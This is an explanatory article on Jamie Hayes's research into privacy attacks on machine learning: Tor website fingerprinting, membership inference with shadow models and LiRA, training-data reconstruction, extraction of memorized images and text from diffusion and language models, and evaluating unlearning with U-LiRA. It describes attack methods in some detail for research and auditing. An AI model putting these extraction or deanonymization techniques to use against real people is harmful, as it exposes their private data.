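# Jamie Hayes on memorization, privacy attacks and the evaluation of machine unlearning

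## Who Jamie Hayes is and what privacy attacks measure

Jamie Hayes is a computer scientist at Google DeepMind who works on the privacy and security of machine learning. Much of this research concerns how much a trained model reveals about the particular data it was trained on, and whether methods for removing some of that data's influence work. This removal is called machine unlearning, and it may be needed when people ask a company to delete their records or when a developer wants to remove dangerous information from a model.

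Before studying these questions, Hayes worked on network privacy as a research student of George Danezis at University College London. *k-fingerprinting* (Hayes and Danezis, 2015) describes an attack that identifies which web page a person is loading over Tor, a network that passes traffic through relays to hide its destination. Without decrypting anything, the attacker records the number, order and timing of packets for the pages they care about, trains a classifier on these traces, and matches new traffic against them. When tested on 30 Tor-only sites among 100,000 other pages, the attack identified the right site 85% of the time and wrongly flagged as few as 0.02% of the other pages. Error rates varied widely from page to page, as they did in Hayes's later work on models, so some browsing was much more exposed than the average suggested.

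Hayes also worked on defenses. In *The Loopix Anonymity System*, Piotrowska, Hayes and colleagues (2017) built a messaging network that hides who is writing to whom, even from someone watching every link. Relays hold each message for a random time, and users send a steady stream of dummy messages to hide the real ones.

Hayes was publishing from DeepMind by 2022, and a July 2026 paper still lists Google DeepMind as the affiliation. The online bibliography *Jamie Hayes* lists at least 71 papers from 2015 to 2025, which also cover watermarks for AI-generated text and attacks that hide instructions in a model's input. These papers are the evidence for Hayes's views, but nearly all have several authors, so Hayes shares the positions in them with co-authors.

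### Memorization and three kinds of attack

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error on the training examples. Some of the improvement comes from learning patterns that also hold for new data, and some from fitting individual examples. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which standard neural networks fitted datasets with entirely random labels. Random labels follow no pattern, so a network that gets them right must have stored them. Memorization here means that a model assigns a particular training example a much higher probability than general predictability explains. A language model can complete "the capital of France is" without having memorized any one document, but one that completes a stranger's phone number has probably memorized that number.

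Privacy attacks differ in what the attacker starts with and what they learn. In membership inference, the attacker already has a complete record and some access to the model, and learns only whether the record was in the training data. Even that can be damaging. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) give the example of a model trained on patients with a certain disease, where membership reveals the diagnosis.

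In a reconstruction attack, the attacker doesn't have the record and tries to work out its contents from the model and perhaps some side knowledge. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, use the example of a social network where anyone can see who is a member but not the photos that members share privately. Extraction means getting a model to reproduce a memorized training example in its output, for example by prompting a language model with the first half of a document. An image classifier can't leak a photo this way because it outputs only labels or scores, but its parameters may still hold enough information to reconstruct one.

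### Shadow models and the likelihood ratio

A membership attacker needs to know how a model behaves on examples from its training set and how it behaves on others, but doesn't know which examples the target model was trained on. Shokri and colleagues worked around this with shadow models, which the attacker trains on data of their own choosing to imitate the target. Since the attacker knows what went into each shadow model, they can label its outputs "in" or "out" and train a classifier to tell the two apart. Against models trained on 10,000 retail records, the method reached a median accuracy of 94% for those built with Google's commercial service and 74% for those built with Amazon's.

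This is a population attack because it learns its decision rule from the pooled outputs on many examples. Carlini and colleagues (not including Hayes) introduced the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, which builds a separate rule for each example. For one image *x* with correct label *y*, LiRA works as follows.

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random subsets of the data, arranged so that half of the subsets contain *x* and half do not. Carlini and colleagues mostly used 256 models. The same pool serves for every example, since each example falls in half of the subsets.
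2. They record the probability *p* that each shadow model gives to label *y*, and convert it to the score log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Raw probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, while these scores follow something close to a bell curve.
3. They fit one Gaussian, a bell curve with its own mean and variance, to the "in" scores and another to the "out" scores.
4. They query the target model on *x*, compute its score, and divide the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve. A high ratio points to membership.

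The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics justifies the last step, because it shows that thresholding this ratio gives the best possible test at any fixed rate of false alarms. LiRA only approximates this test, since it replaces whole models with single scores and assumes the scores are Gaussian. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes LiRA as state of the art but notes that it may be suboptimal where the Gaussian assumption fails.

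An invented example shows the advantage of using a separate rule for each image. An ordinary picture of a truck scores about 5.2 on models trained with it and 5.0 on models trained without it, while a strange picture of a truck scores 4 with and −1 without. The target model gives the ordinary picture a 5 and the strange one a 4. A single cut-off at 4.5 would label the ordinary picture a member and the strange one a non-member. LiRA, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout, gives the ordinary picture a ratio of about 0.98, which is almost no evidence either way, and the strange one a ratio of about 268,000. Some examples are easy and score high whether or not the model trained on them, so a high score in a population attack may not be a sign of memorization.

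Carlini and colleagues found this confusion on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes. The simplest population attack flags examples on which the model's error is low, and it was right 60% of the time overall. But among the 1% of images with the lowest error, where it should have been most accurate, it was right only 48% of the time. They therefore argued for judging attacks by how many members they identify when false alarms are very rare. An attack that identifies a few people with certainty can have the same average accuracy as one that does slightly better than chance on everybody, but it is a worse breach of privacy.

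How much better one attack looks than another depends heavily on the measure. On CIFAR-10, with false alarms held to 0.1% of non-members, the method of Shokri and colleagues identified 0.3% of members and LiRA identified 8.4%, though their average accuracy differed by only about four points. The gain was smaller on Wikipedia text, where LiRA identified 1.4% of members and the best earlier attack that also adjusted for each example's difficulty identified 1.1%. LiRA requires training many models, which is easy for a small image classifier but very hard for a large language model.

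### Two early attacks by Hayes and co-authors

In *LOGAN* (2017; journal version 2019), Hayes, Melis and colleagues carried out what they described as the first membership inference attacks on generative models. An image generator outputs only new images, without the confidence score for each input that an attacker can get from a classifier. The attack uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator, trained against it, tries to distinguish them from real ones. An overfitted discriminator gives its training images a higher probability of being real.

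An attacker with white-box access, meaning access to the parameters, runs all the suspect images through the target's discriminator, ranks them by that probability, and marks the top *n* as members, where *n* is the size of the training set. An attacker with black-box access has only generated images, so they train their own GAN on those images and use its discriminator instead. The table shows the share of training images each attack found in its best runs.

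| Attack | Faces | CIFAR-10 | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Black-box | 40% | 37% | 22% |
| Black-box, with part of the data already known | 60% | 58% | 81% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The striking results in the white-box row depend on overfitting and on the attacker obtaining the discriminator, which a developer doesn't need to release. BEGAN, one of the GAN designs, barely overfitted on CIFAR-10, and the white-box attack on it found only 19% of the members. On the retina scans, the one medical dataset, the plain black-box attack was hardly better than guessing.

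Balle and colleagues studied attacks that try to reconstruct a whole training record rather than infer one bit about it. Their "informed adversary" knows the training algorithm, the finished model's parameters, and every training example except one. A real attacker is unlikely to know all this, but the researchers chose this setting because a defense that holds against such an attacker also holds against weaker ones.

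For simple models such as logistic regression, the attacker can calculate the missing record using algebra. At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples (the directions in which each would push the parameters) sum to zero. The attacker adds up the gradients of the examples they know, and the missing record's gradient must be the negative of that sum. They can then solve for the record, whether or not the model has overfitted.

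Neural networks allow no such formula, so the attacker learns the inverse from examples. They train thousands of shadow models, each on the known data plus a different substitute image, and then train another network to predict the substitute image from a model's parameters. This network takes the real model's parameters and outputs a guess at the missing image. Balle and colleagues compared the error of these guesses with the error of the closest image the attacker already had. On CIFAR-10, the average squared error was 0.0049 for the reconstructions and 0.0291 for the closest image. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the figures were 0.0089 and 0.0232. The attacker must therefore have extracted information about the missing image from the model. The attack also worked when the attacker could see only the model's output scores.

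These were small networks, and the CIFAR-10 classifiers were only about 40% accurate. The attacker also needed to know the random parameter values from which training started. Without these values, the error on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.0931, far worse than the nearest neighbor, and on MNIST even five million shadow models did not help. An attacker knows the starting values when a developer fine-tunes a public model, as is common.

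### Differential privacy

A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is private, since a better attack may succeed. Differential privacy guarantees a limit on what any attack can learn about one record, including attacks nobody has invented. A training procedure *M* is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results, P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ. When ε and δ are small, adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise at every training step. The noise reduces accuracy. In *LOGAN*, for example, the GANs produced very poor images at any ε below 10.

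The amount of noise needed depends on the attack one wants to prevent. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) derives an upper bound on the success probability of any reconstruction attack. The attacker is assumed to see every noisy gradient and to have narrowed the missing record down to a list of candidates, ten by default, so blind guessing succeeds with probability κ = 1/10. The bound is the highest probability that any set of training results can have when the record is present, given that the set would have probability at most κ if the record were absent. An earlier bound from Balle and colleagues, κ · e^ε for the case δ = 0, is useless at ε = 4 because it comes to about 5.5, and no probability can exceed 1.

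The new ceiling is informative at that level, and an actual attack came close to it. With ε fixed at 4, the ceiling rose from roughly 0.20 when each step used about 1% of the data to roughly 0.35 when each step used 99%. The attack's success probability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.32. A developer who reports only ε therefore leaves out part of what determines the risk of reconstruction. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) gives a procedure for computing a bound of this kind for a deployed model from the noise and sampling rate of each training run.

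### Exact and inexact unlearning

Differential privacy has to be in place before training starts, whereas unlearning is applied to a model that has already been trained. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) split the training data into the forget set, which contains the examples to unlearn, and the retain set, which contains everything else. The surest way to unlearn is to retrain from scratch on the retain set alone. The forget set cannot have influenced the new model, so retraining is the standard of comparison for every method that uses less compute. The comparison has to be between distributions of models, because training is random and two runs on identical data end with different parameters.

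Retraining is expensive, and it would have to be repeated as deletion requests arrive over time. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost over $100 million to train. Exact unlearning guarantees the same distribution of models as retraining, and some schemes achieve this at a lower cost. One splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions. A deletion then requires retraining only the model trained on the affected part. However, each model has less data to learn from, and requests spread over many parts can raise the cost to that of full retraining.

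Inexact unlearning starts from the finished model and adjusts it, for example with further training that raises the error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. This takes much less computation than retraining but only approximates its result, usually without a guarantee. Developers have to show by experiment that the approximation is good, usually by running a membership inference attack on the forget set. A method passes if the attacker cannot tell unlearned examples from examples that were never in training. Most of the attacks in use were population attacks. Hayes and colleagues adapted LiRA to unlearning, as U-LiRA, to find out how many of the methods that passed would still pass a stronger test.

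## How much training data can be extracted from a model

A developer's need for unlearning depends partly on how much of the training data its model can reproduce. Hayes has studied this through extraction attacks, first on image generators and then on language models.

### Image generators in 2023

By 2022 the leading image generators were diffusion models. During training, a diffusion model receives images with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually guided by a written prompt. Some researchers had proposed sharing generated images in place of private ones, assuming that these models don't reproduce their training data.

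Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, with Hayes as one of three joint first authors. Their main target was Stable Diffusion, an open model trained on 160 million images. They expected the model to memorize repeated images more readily, so they took the captions of the 350,000 images with the most near-duplicates in the training set. They generated 500 images from each caption, 175 million in total.

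To find the copies among these, the researchers flagged a prompt when at least 10 of its 500 images nearly matched one another. The same prompt normally gives a different picture each time because the starting noise differs, so if many come out almost the same, the model is probably reproducing something it memorized. Comparing whole images produced false matches between pictures that merely shared a gray background, so the researchers cut each image into 16 tiles and judged similarity by the least similar pair of tiles.

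They then checked the flagged images against the real training images. On a scale where 0 means identical pixels and 1 is the largest possible difference, 94 images were within 0.15 of a training image. Inspection by eye brought the total to 109. That is about one for every 3,200 prompts, even though they had picked the prompts most likely to work. Their standard for a copy was strict enough to exclude a new but recognizable picture of Barack Obama. More than half of the extracted images were photographs of a recognizable person.

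Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-copies in the training set, but this overstates how much duplication matters because the search targeted duplicated images. The researchers also tried to extract the 10,000 most unusual images in Stable Diffusion's training set and extracted none. Imagen, a larger, non-public Google model, reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images and 3 of the 500 most unusual, each of which appeared only once. Duplication therefore raises the risk of extraction, but a model can memorize an image without it. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to Imagen's size, longer training and smaller dataset.

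Hayes and his co-authors studied the causes of memorization more closely in 16 small diffusion models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. A fixed distance threshold didn't work for finding copies, because almost any picture of a blue sky is close to some other one. They counted a generated image as a copy only if it was much closer to one training image than to the 50 next closest. Among about a million generated images, they found copies of 1,280 different training images, or 2.5% of the dataset. Removing 5,275 near-duplicates before training reduced the number to 986.

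Hayes used LiRA to run the membership inference attacks on these small models. Hayes also ran an attack in which the attacker has half of an image and tries to recover the rest. The model fills in the missing half 5,000 times, and the attacker keeps the ten versions that score best relative to a shadow model that wasn't trained on the image. These versions were closer to the original when the target model had been trained on the original.

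GANs, an older type of image generator, leaked fewer training images than diffusion models. The researchers generated a million images from each model and extracted 301 training images from the better of two diffusion models and 150 from StyleGAN-ADA, a GAN with the same score for image quality. A likely reason is that a diffusion model is trained directly to restore the training images, while a GAN's generator never receives them and learns about them only through the discriminator. The researchers also extracted 244 of the same images from both one of their own GANs and their diffusion models, when chance would give about 10, so some images are evidently easier to memorize whatever the type of model.

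Differential privacy should limit this leakage, but when the researchers tried DP-SGD, training failed even at ε of around 50. Webster (2023) soon extracted images with far less computation in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, including from newer systems whose developers had removed duplicates. However, *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier methods relied on such things as known captions or a training set that the attacker could search, which an outsider may lack.

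### Why one query to a language model is not enough

The usual test for language models is called discoverable extraction. The tester splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). They then give the model the prefix and check whether it continues with the exact suffix. Most studies use greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token. The same prompt then always gives the same output, so one query per passage is enough. Many developers report the share of passages extracted this way when they release a model.

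*Measuring memorization through probabilistic discoverable extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how this test can miss a memorized passage. The researchers gave Pythia 12B, an open model with public training data, the start of a Wikipedia article about a Polish village. With greedy decoding, the model placed the village south-west of the town of Sierakowice instead of east of it, but got nearly everything else right. The test counts the passage as not extracted. Most people, however, use models that sample, choosing each token at random according to its probability. With sampling, the model produced the exact suffix 9.74% of the time.

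Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability *p_z* that the model produces the suffix of a passage *z* in one try. The chance of getting it at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p_z*)^*n*. They call a passage (*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable if this chance is at least *p*, which requires

*n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *p_z*).

In one of their examples, *p_z* is 16.2%. An attacker would need about 6 tries on average (1/0.162), and 17 tries for a 95% chance of success, since log(0.05)/log(0.838) is 16.95. A tester can calculate *p_z* without making these tries, by running the true passage through the model once and multiplying together the probabilities of the tokens in the suffix.

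Counting repeated tries makes sense when an attacker can recognize the right answer. Someone who wants a credit card number can check each candidate elsewhere, so one correct output among many wrong ones may be enough. A developer can also choose *n* to match the number of queries they allow, and set a lower *p* for phone numbers than for stock phrases.

The table gives results for 10,000 passages from the emails of the energy company Enron, which are in Pythia's training data. The model sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at each step.

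| Model | Extracted with greedy decoding | Maximum with repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The gap is large and grows with the size of the model, but the last column is an upper limit that few users would approach. It includes every passage that the model could produce given unlimited tries, however improbable. The greedy rate can even overstate what a user could extract with only a few queries. When a passage counted only if it had at least an even chance of appearing in the tries allowed, Pythia 2.8B needed more than 17 tries per passage to reach the greedy rate. This happens because a suffix can have the most likely token at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 95%, the model will produce all 50 in a row only about 8% of the time.

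Greedy decoding can also misrank models by how much training data they reveal. It made Pythia 1B look easier to extract data from than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size that also trained on the Enron emails, but with sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher extraction rate for any number of tries. The paper appeared at a conference in 2025 as *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, and the privacy-auditing framework *PrivacyGuard* (2025) includes the paper's measure.

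A model allowed many tries may eventually produce a passage it never memorized. Hayes and colleagues checked for this with spam emails that were not in the training data. They allowed Pythia 2.8B 500,000 tries per passage and required a 90% chance of success. By this standard, the model could produce 4.4% of the Enron suffixes and 0.3% of the spam suffixes. The low rate for spam is reassuring, but spam and office email may differ in how hard they are to predict.

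### Comparing with text the model never saw

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), with Hayes as third author, made this kind of comparison a formal part of the test in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. They argue that reproducing a training passage is evidence of memorization only if the model is much less likely to produce similar text from outside its training data.

Without the comparison, a method can wrongly count a sentence as memorized. An earlier method searches for a prompt that makes a model output a given sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues used it to get a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky out of Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023. They then did the same with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, after the model was trained. The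 model may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but the method's success doesn't prove it.

Their own test uses control passages that the model cannot have seen, matched to the training passages in source, format and length. They score both sets the same way, for instance by *p_z*, and set a limit on the false positive rate. With 5,000 controls and a limit of 0.1%, a training passage must score higher than the fifth-highest control. If the controls are well matched, an unseen passage is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so it would pass by chance at most 0.1% of the time. A passage that doesn't pass may still be memorized in a way that this prompt doesn't reveal.

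They applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, using 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in that data and 5,000 from entries dated after the data ended. With greedy decoding and a 50-token prefix, the model reproduced 7.54% of the 10-token suffixes from its training data. The false-positive floor, the rate at which the same test would flag unseen passages, was 1.84%. General predictability would therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate, though the test doesn't identify which matches it explains.

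With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced only 0.74% of training passages, compared with 0.04% of control passages. That 0.04% was a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data. Long matches are rarer than short ones but are much better evidence of memorization. When the researchers scored passages by probability and accepted 0.1% false positives, 2.64% of passages counted as memorized with 50-token suffixes and 1.06% with 10-token suffixes. A study that reports only short matches, without controls, can easily exaggerate how much a model has memorized.

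### Memorized text that nobody could extract

For single books, Cooper and colleagues compared a title in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a newer book by the same author. They first removed quotations of older works from the newer book. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model had probably seen many times. They then slid a 50-token window through both books and calculated the probability of each suffix given the 50 tokens before it. They used the highest probability in the newer book as the threshold for the older one.

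By this standard the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. But with 100,000 tries per passage and a 95% chance of success, someone could extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word.

Both figures can be right because they use different cut-offs. The cut-off for *The Da Vinci Code* was a probability of 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token suffix, which is an average of about 38% per token. No 50-token stretch of the newer book reached it. To appear within 100,000 tries, a suffix needs a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, or an average of roughly 81% per token. Much of *The Da Vinci Code* falls between these two cut-offs. The model predicts those passages far better than it could if they had not been in its training data, but not well enough to produce them within 100,000 tries. A passage at the lower cut-off would take about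 3 × 10²¹ tries, which at a thousand per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe.

Cooper and colleagues therefore use the term "extractable memorization" only for passages that both pass the comparison and appear within a realistic number of tries. The lower figure is closer to what users could get out of the model, and the higher figure is closer to how much of the book left a trace in it.

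The book results are less certain than the Wikipedia ones because each threshold comes from one control book and has an unknown false positive rate. Another novel by the same author might contain a more predictable passage. But the result for *The Da Vinci Code* does not depend much on the exact threshold, since 55.6% of the book still passed when the researchers raised it 100,000-fold.

### The dispute over what extraction proves

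Lawyers now often cite extraction research in court cases, so it matters whether an extracted passage shows that a model trained on it. Liu and co-authors (2025) are among those who doubt that it does. As Cooper and colleagues describe the objection, models can complete passages word for word even when their training data did not contain those passages in that form, which would make extraction unreliable evidence of memorization.

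Cooper and colleagues reply that such experiments overlook near-duplicates. Removing a passage from the training data achieves little if lightly edited copies remain, because the model still trains on nearly the same text. They also consider the conclusion too broad. Even if one extraction method fails to distinguish passages in the training data from passages outside it, another that does distinguish them can still provide good evidence.

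The second point seems right, and the Wikipedia results support it, since the model reproduced long training passages far more often than long unseen ones. The first is partly a matter of definition. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as part of the training data if a close enough variant of it was there. That definition is reasonable for studying what the model has memorized, but it is less helpful to an author who wants to know whether a developer used their particular copy, because passing the test doesn't reveal which version the model was trained on. Both sides agree that a matching output is not proof by itself.

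Good controls are sometimes impossible to find. For example, there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester would have to use other mysteries that the model hasn't seen, which would support a weaker claim.

### Copies that are not exact

Most of these figures count only exact matches, so they leave out outputs that differ from the original by a word or two. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, including Hayes, 2026) presents a method that uses little compute to put a lower bound on the probability of such near-copies. Counting near-copies raised the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%.

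*Extracting alignment data in open models* (October 2025), which Hayes also co-wrote, goes further and looks for outputs with the same meaning as a training example. Alignment data here means the examples that developers use after the main phase of training to teach a model skills such as following instructions or solving math problems. The paper compares texts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and estimates that matching strings of characters would undercount the extracted data at least tenfold. A math problem that comes back with different names and slightly different wording would fail a string comparison but is just as useful to a competitor who wants to train a model on it. Text the model never saw in training can also pass a looser test more easily, so a tenfold higher count does not by itself mean ten times as much memorization.

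## Testing whether a model has really unlearned an example

Extraction tests can't establish that unlearning has worked. As the results for *The Da Vinci Code* showed, a passage can leave a strong trace in a model even when the model is too unlikely to generate it for anyone to extract it. Strong enough membership inference attacks can detect such traces. Hayes was the first author of *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, which came out in March 2024 and appeared at a conference in 2025. The paper argues that most tests of unlearning used attacks too weak to find the traces that remained.

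### How U-LiRA works

To test unlearning, a tester either trains a model on an example and then makes it unlearn that example, or trains a model without the example. An attacker receives the model and the example and guesses which happened. If unlearning perfectly matched training without the example, no attacker could be right more than half the time.

A population attack uses one rule for every example in this game, so it can miss a failure completely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each example's score has a variance of 1 across training runs. Example A's score averages 2 in retrained models and 0 in unlearned ones, and example B's averages the reverse. Pooled over both examples, the retrained and unlearned scores have the same distribution, so a population attack is right 50% of the time. An attacker with a separate rule for each example can guess "unlearned" when the score is below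 1 on A or above 1 on B, and will be right about 84% of the time.

U-LiRA finds such rules by adapting LiRA. For one image with a known label, it works as follows.

1. The attacker draws a training set that includes the image, trains a shadow model on it, and unlearns the image with the method under test.
2. They train another shadow model on the same data without the image.
3. They repeat both steps many times and, as in LiRA, fit one Gaussian to the unlearned models' scores on the image and another to the retrained models' scores.
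4. They compute the target model's score and divide the height of the "unlearned" curve at that point by the sum of both heights. If the result is above 1/2, they guess that the image was in the training data and then unlearned.

In the invented example, a score of 0 on A gives an 88% probability that the model unlearned A, while the same score on B gives 12%. The attack differs from LiRA in step 1, where the shadow models go through unlearning as well as training, so the attacker learns how a particular unlearning method affects a particular image.

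### Results on image classifiers

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For each unlearning method, they ran the method on 40 forget sets per classifier, each containing 200 images from one class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. Half of these served as shadow models and half as targets. Each image had 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it. The researchers tuned each method and discarded runs that failed the method's own success criteria, so the results show the methods in a favorable light.

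Most of the methods continue training in some form. GradDesc trains further on the retain set and relies on the model gradually forgetting the rest. NegGrad raises the error on the forget set, and NegGrad+ combines the two methods. SPARSITY trains on the retain set while pushing many parameters toward zero. CF-k retrains only the layers nearest the output.

Hayes had helped develop another of the methods, SCRUB, with Kurmanji and others in 2023. SCRUB alternates between pushing the model's predictions on the forget set away from those of the original model and keeping its predictions on the retain set close to them. One version then goes back to the point during unlearning when the error on the forget set was closest to the error on similar images the model never saw. This is meant to keep the model from doing suspiciously badly on the images it has unlearned.

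For comparison, the researchers used the strongest population attack they had tried. It trains a classifier on the target model's outputs for half of the forget set and an equal number of unseen images, and tests it on the other halves. Before unlearning, this attack and U-LiRA were both right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with SCRUB or SPARSITY, the two best methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times larger. For example, if the population attack was right 55% of the time, U-LiRA was right 60% to 65% of the time. The methods removed some of the evidence of membership, but considerably less than the weaker attack suggested.

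The effect also varied between images. Every method made some images in the forget set easier to identify than before, and CF-k, with the settings used here, changed little for most images in the set. When the researchers tried SCRUB on two other classes, it again reduced the overall risk, but U-LiRA still identified some images with high confidence.

Unlearning can also reduce the privacy of people who never asked for deletion. NegGrad+ raised U-LiRA's confidence about the membership of nearly 70% of the retained images, and SCRUB, SPARSITY and CF-k also reduced the privacy of many retained images. This is probably because these methods train further on the retain set and so overfit to it. Hayes and colleagues suggest using differential privacy during this extra training.

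### Results on a language model

The researchers then tested PaLM 2 S, a Google language model from 2023. Training shadow models from scratch would have cost too much, so they fine-tuned the existing model on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses and 300 that they made up. These 300 were 100 random strings, 100 invented pieces of personal information, such as a named person's salary, and 100 false answers, such as that the moon is made of cheddar and cardboard. After 15 passes through the data, the model reproduced all 300 when prompted.

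They made 20 fine-tuned models with these additions and 20 without. They then unlearned one type of addition at a time from the first group, using GradDesc or NegGrad for ten passes. U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80% for the personal information or the false answers, while the population attack was much less accurate. For the random strings, U-LiRA's accuracy dropped sharply after two passes of GradDesc but returned to its original level by the tenth.

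These models had trained on each secret 15 times, and a model trained on a record only once would probably retain less evidence of it to remove. The experiment also used only ten shadow models of each kind for U-LiRA. It is therefore a better guide to unlearning from a small fine-tuning dataset than from web-scale pretraining text.

### Why the methods fail

The random strings show one cause. Unlearning lowered the probability the model gave them until, after two passes, it was about what it would have been if the model had never trained on them. Further unlearning made them far less likely than any unseen string, which also made them identifiable. A method has to stop at the right moment, but that moment differs between examples because a model forgets some faster than others. SCRUB chooses its stopping point by the average error on the forget set, so that point can be right on average but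 wrong for many individual images.

Hayes and colleagues tried to solve this with an unlearning method designed to resist U-LiRA. For each random string, they calculated its average log-probability in models that had never trained on it. They excluded a string from further unlearning steps once its log-probability had fallen to that level, and stopped when more than half of the strings had been excluded. But the probabilities of the excluded strings kept falling, probably because the model was learning to assign low probability to all random strings. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

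Randomness in training makes the problem harder. The researchers took one image on which U-LiRA did well and made 100 models that had unlearned it, differing only in the order they processed the data. On average, U-LiRA gave a probability above 90% that the image had been in training, but it was wrong for ten of the models. A developer who audits a single model might get one of those ten. Lanyon and colleagues (2025) report that studies of unlearning commonly train the original model only once, so their results may also depend on chance.

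Hayes and colleagues conclude that inexact methods could work but would need very precise tuning for each example. They doubt that any one setting will give the same protection for all models and data.

### How strong should the attacker be?

U-LiRA assumes an attacker who knows the training procedure, the unlearning method and much of the data, and who can train many models. Few outsiders can do this. Wu and Cao (2025) note in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* that attacks using shadow models tend to perform better but depend on imitating the target accurately, which is difficult in practice. U-LiRA's accuracy is therefore a poor estimate of what a typical attacker would achieve.

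Hayes and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that privacy should hold in the worst case, and that most papers proposing unlearning methods don't specify which attackers the methods are meant to stop. The developer does have the data and the training code, and so can also run the test as an audit. It seems reasonable to demand a strong test before telling people that a model has unlearned their data, though a developer concerned with a narrower threat could justify a weaker one.

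The population attack and U-LiRA ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) cites this to justify using attacks that take little compute, since it tests only whether an addition to a method improves it. Such attacks may be good enough for that purpose, but a hospital that has to delete a patient's record needs to know how much evidence of the record remains, which a ranking doesn't show.

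U-LiRA can also have low accuracy when unlearning has failed, because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the unlearned scores formed two peaks but had nearly the same overall mean and variance as the retrained scores. U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time, while a version that estimated the shape of each distribution from the data was right nearly 80% of the time. On a real CIFAR-10 image with lopsided scores, U-LiRA's accuracy was 50.1% and the other version's was 55.6%.

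### The 2023 unlearning competition

Hayes also helped run a public competition on unlearning at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, from September to November 2023. The 1,121 teams that entered had to take a model that guesses people's ages from photographs and remove the influence of users who had asked for deletion, in roughly a fifth of the time retraining would take. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), on which Hayes is fourth author, describes the scoring and the results.

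The scoring borrows ε and δ from differential privacy, but here they limit the difference between unlearned and retrained models. For each photograph in the forget set, the organizers compared the scores of 512 unlearned models with those of 512 retrained ones. They tried many cut-offs for telling the two groups apart and kept the one that gave the highest estimate of ε:

ε̂ = max{log((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), log((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR)},

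where FPR and FNR are the attack's false positive and false negative rates. A photograph earned 2 points if ε̂ was below 0.5, and the points halved with each further 0.5. Taking δ as 0, an attack that is wrong 40% of the time in each direction gives an ε̂ of 0.41 and the full 2 points. One that is wrong only 20% of the time gives 1.39 and half a point. The organizers averaged the points and reduced the total if the unlearned model was less accurate than a retrained one.

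Most entries first damaged the model, for instance by resetting some layers or adding noise to the parameters, and then repaired it by training on the retain set. Several of the leading entries scored higher than existing methods, including SCRUB. The entry that forgot best removed 99% of the model's parameters and lost the most points for reduced accuracy.

This is progress, but the teams had spent weeks optimizing for this score, while the developers of the older methods had not. When Triantafillou and colleagues tested the methods on a dataset of handwritten characters with little or no retuning, only some of the leading entries still beat the older methods.

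The ranking of methods was stable under most versions of the scoring that used less compute. The exception was the version that used the least, which was the one used in the competition. It started every unlearned model from the same original model, and it ranked one of the leading entries too low. A much simpler measure, the difference in accuracy on the forget set between unlearned and retrained models, was a poor substitute because methods with similar differences had very different scores.

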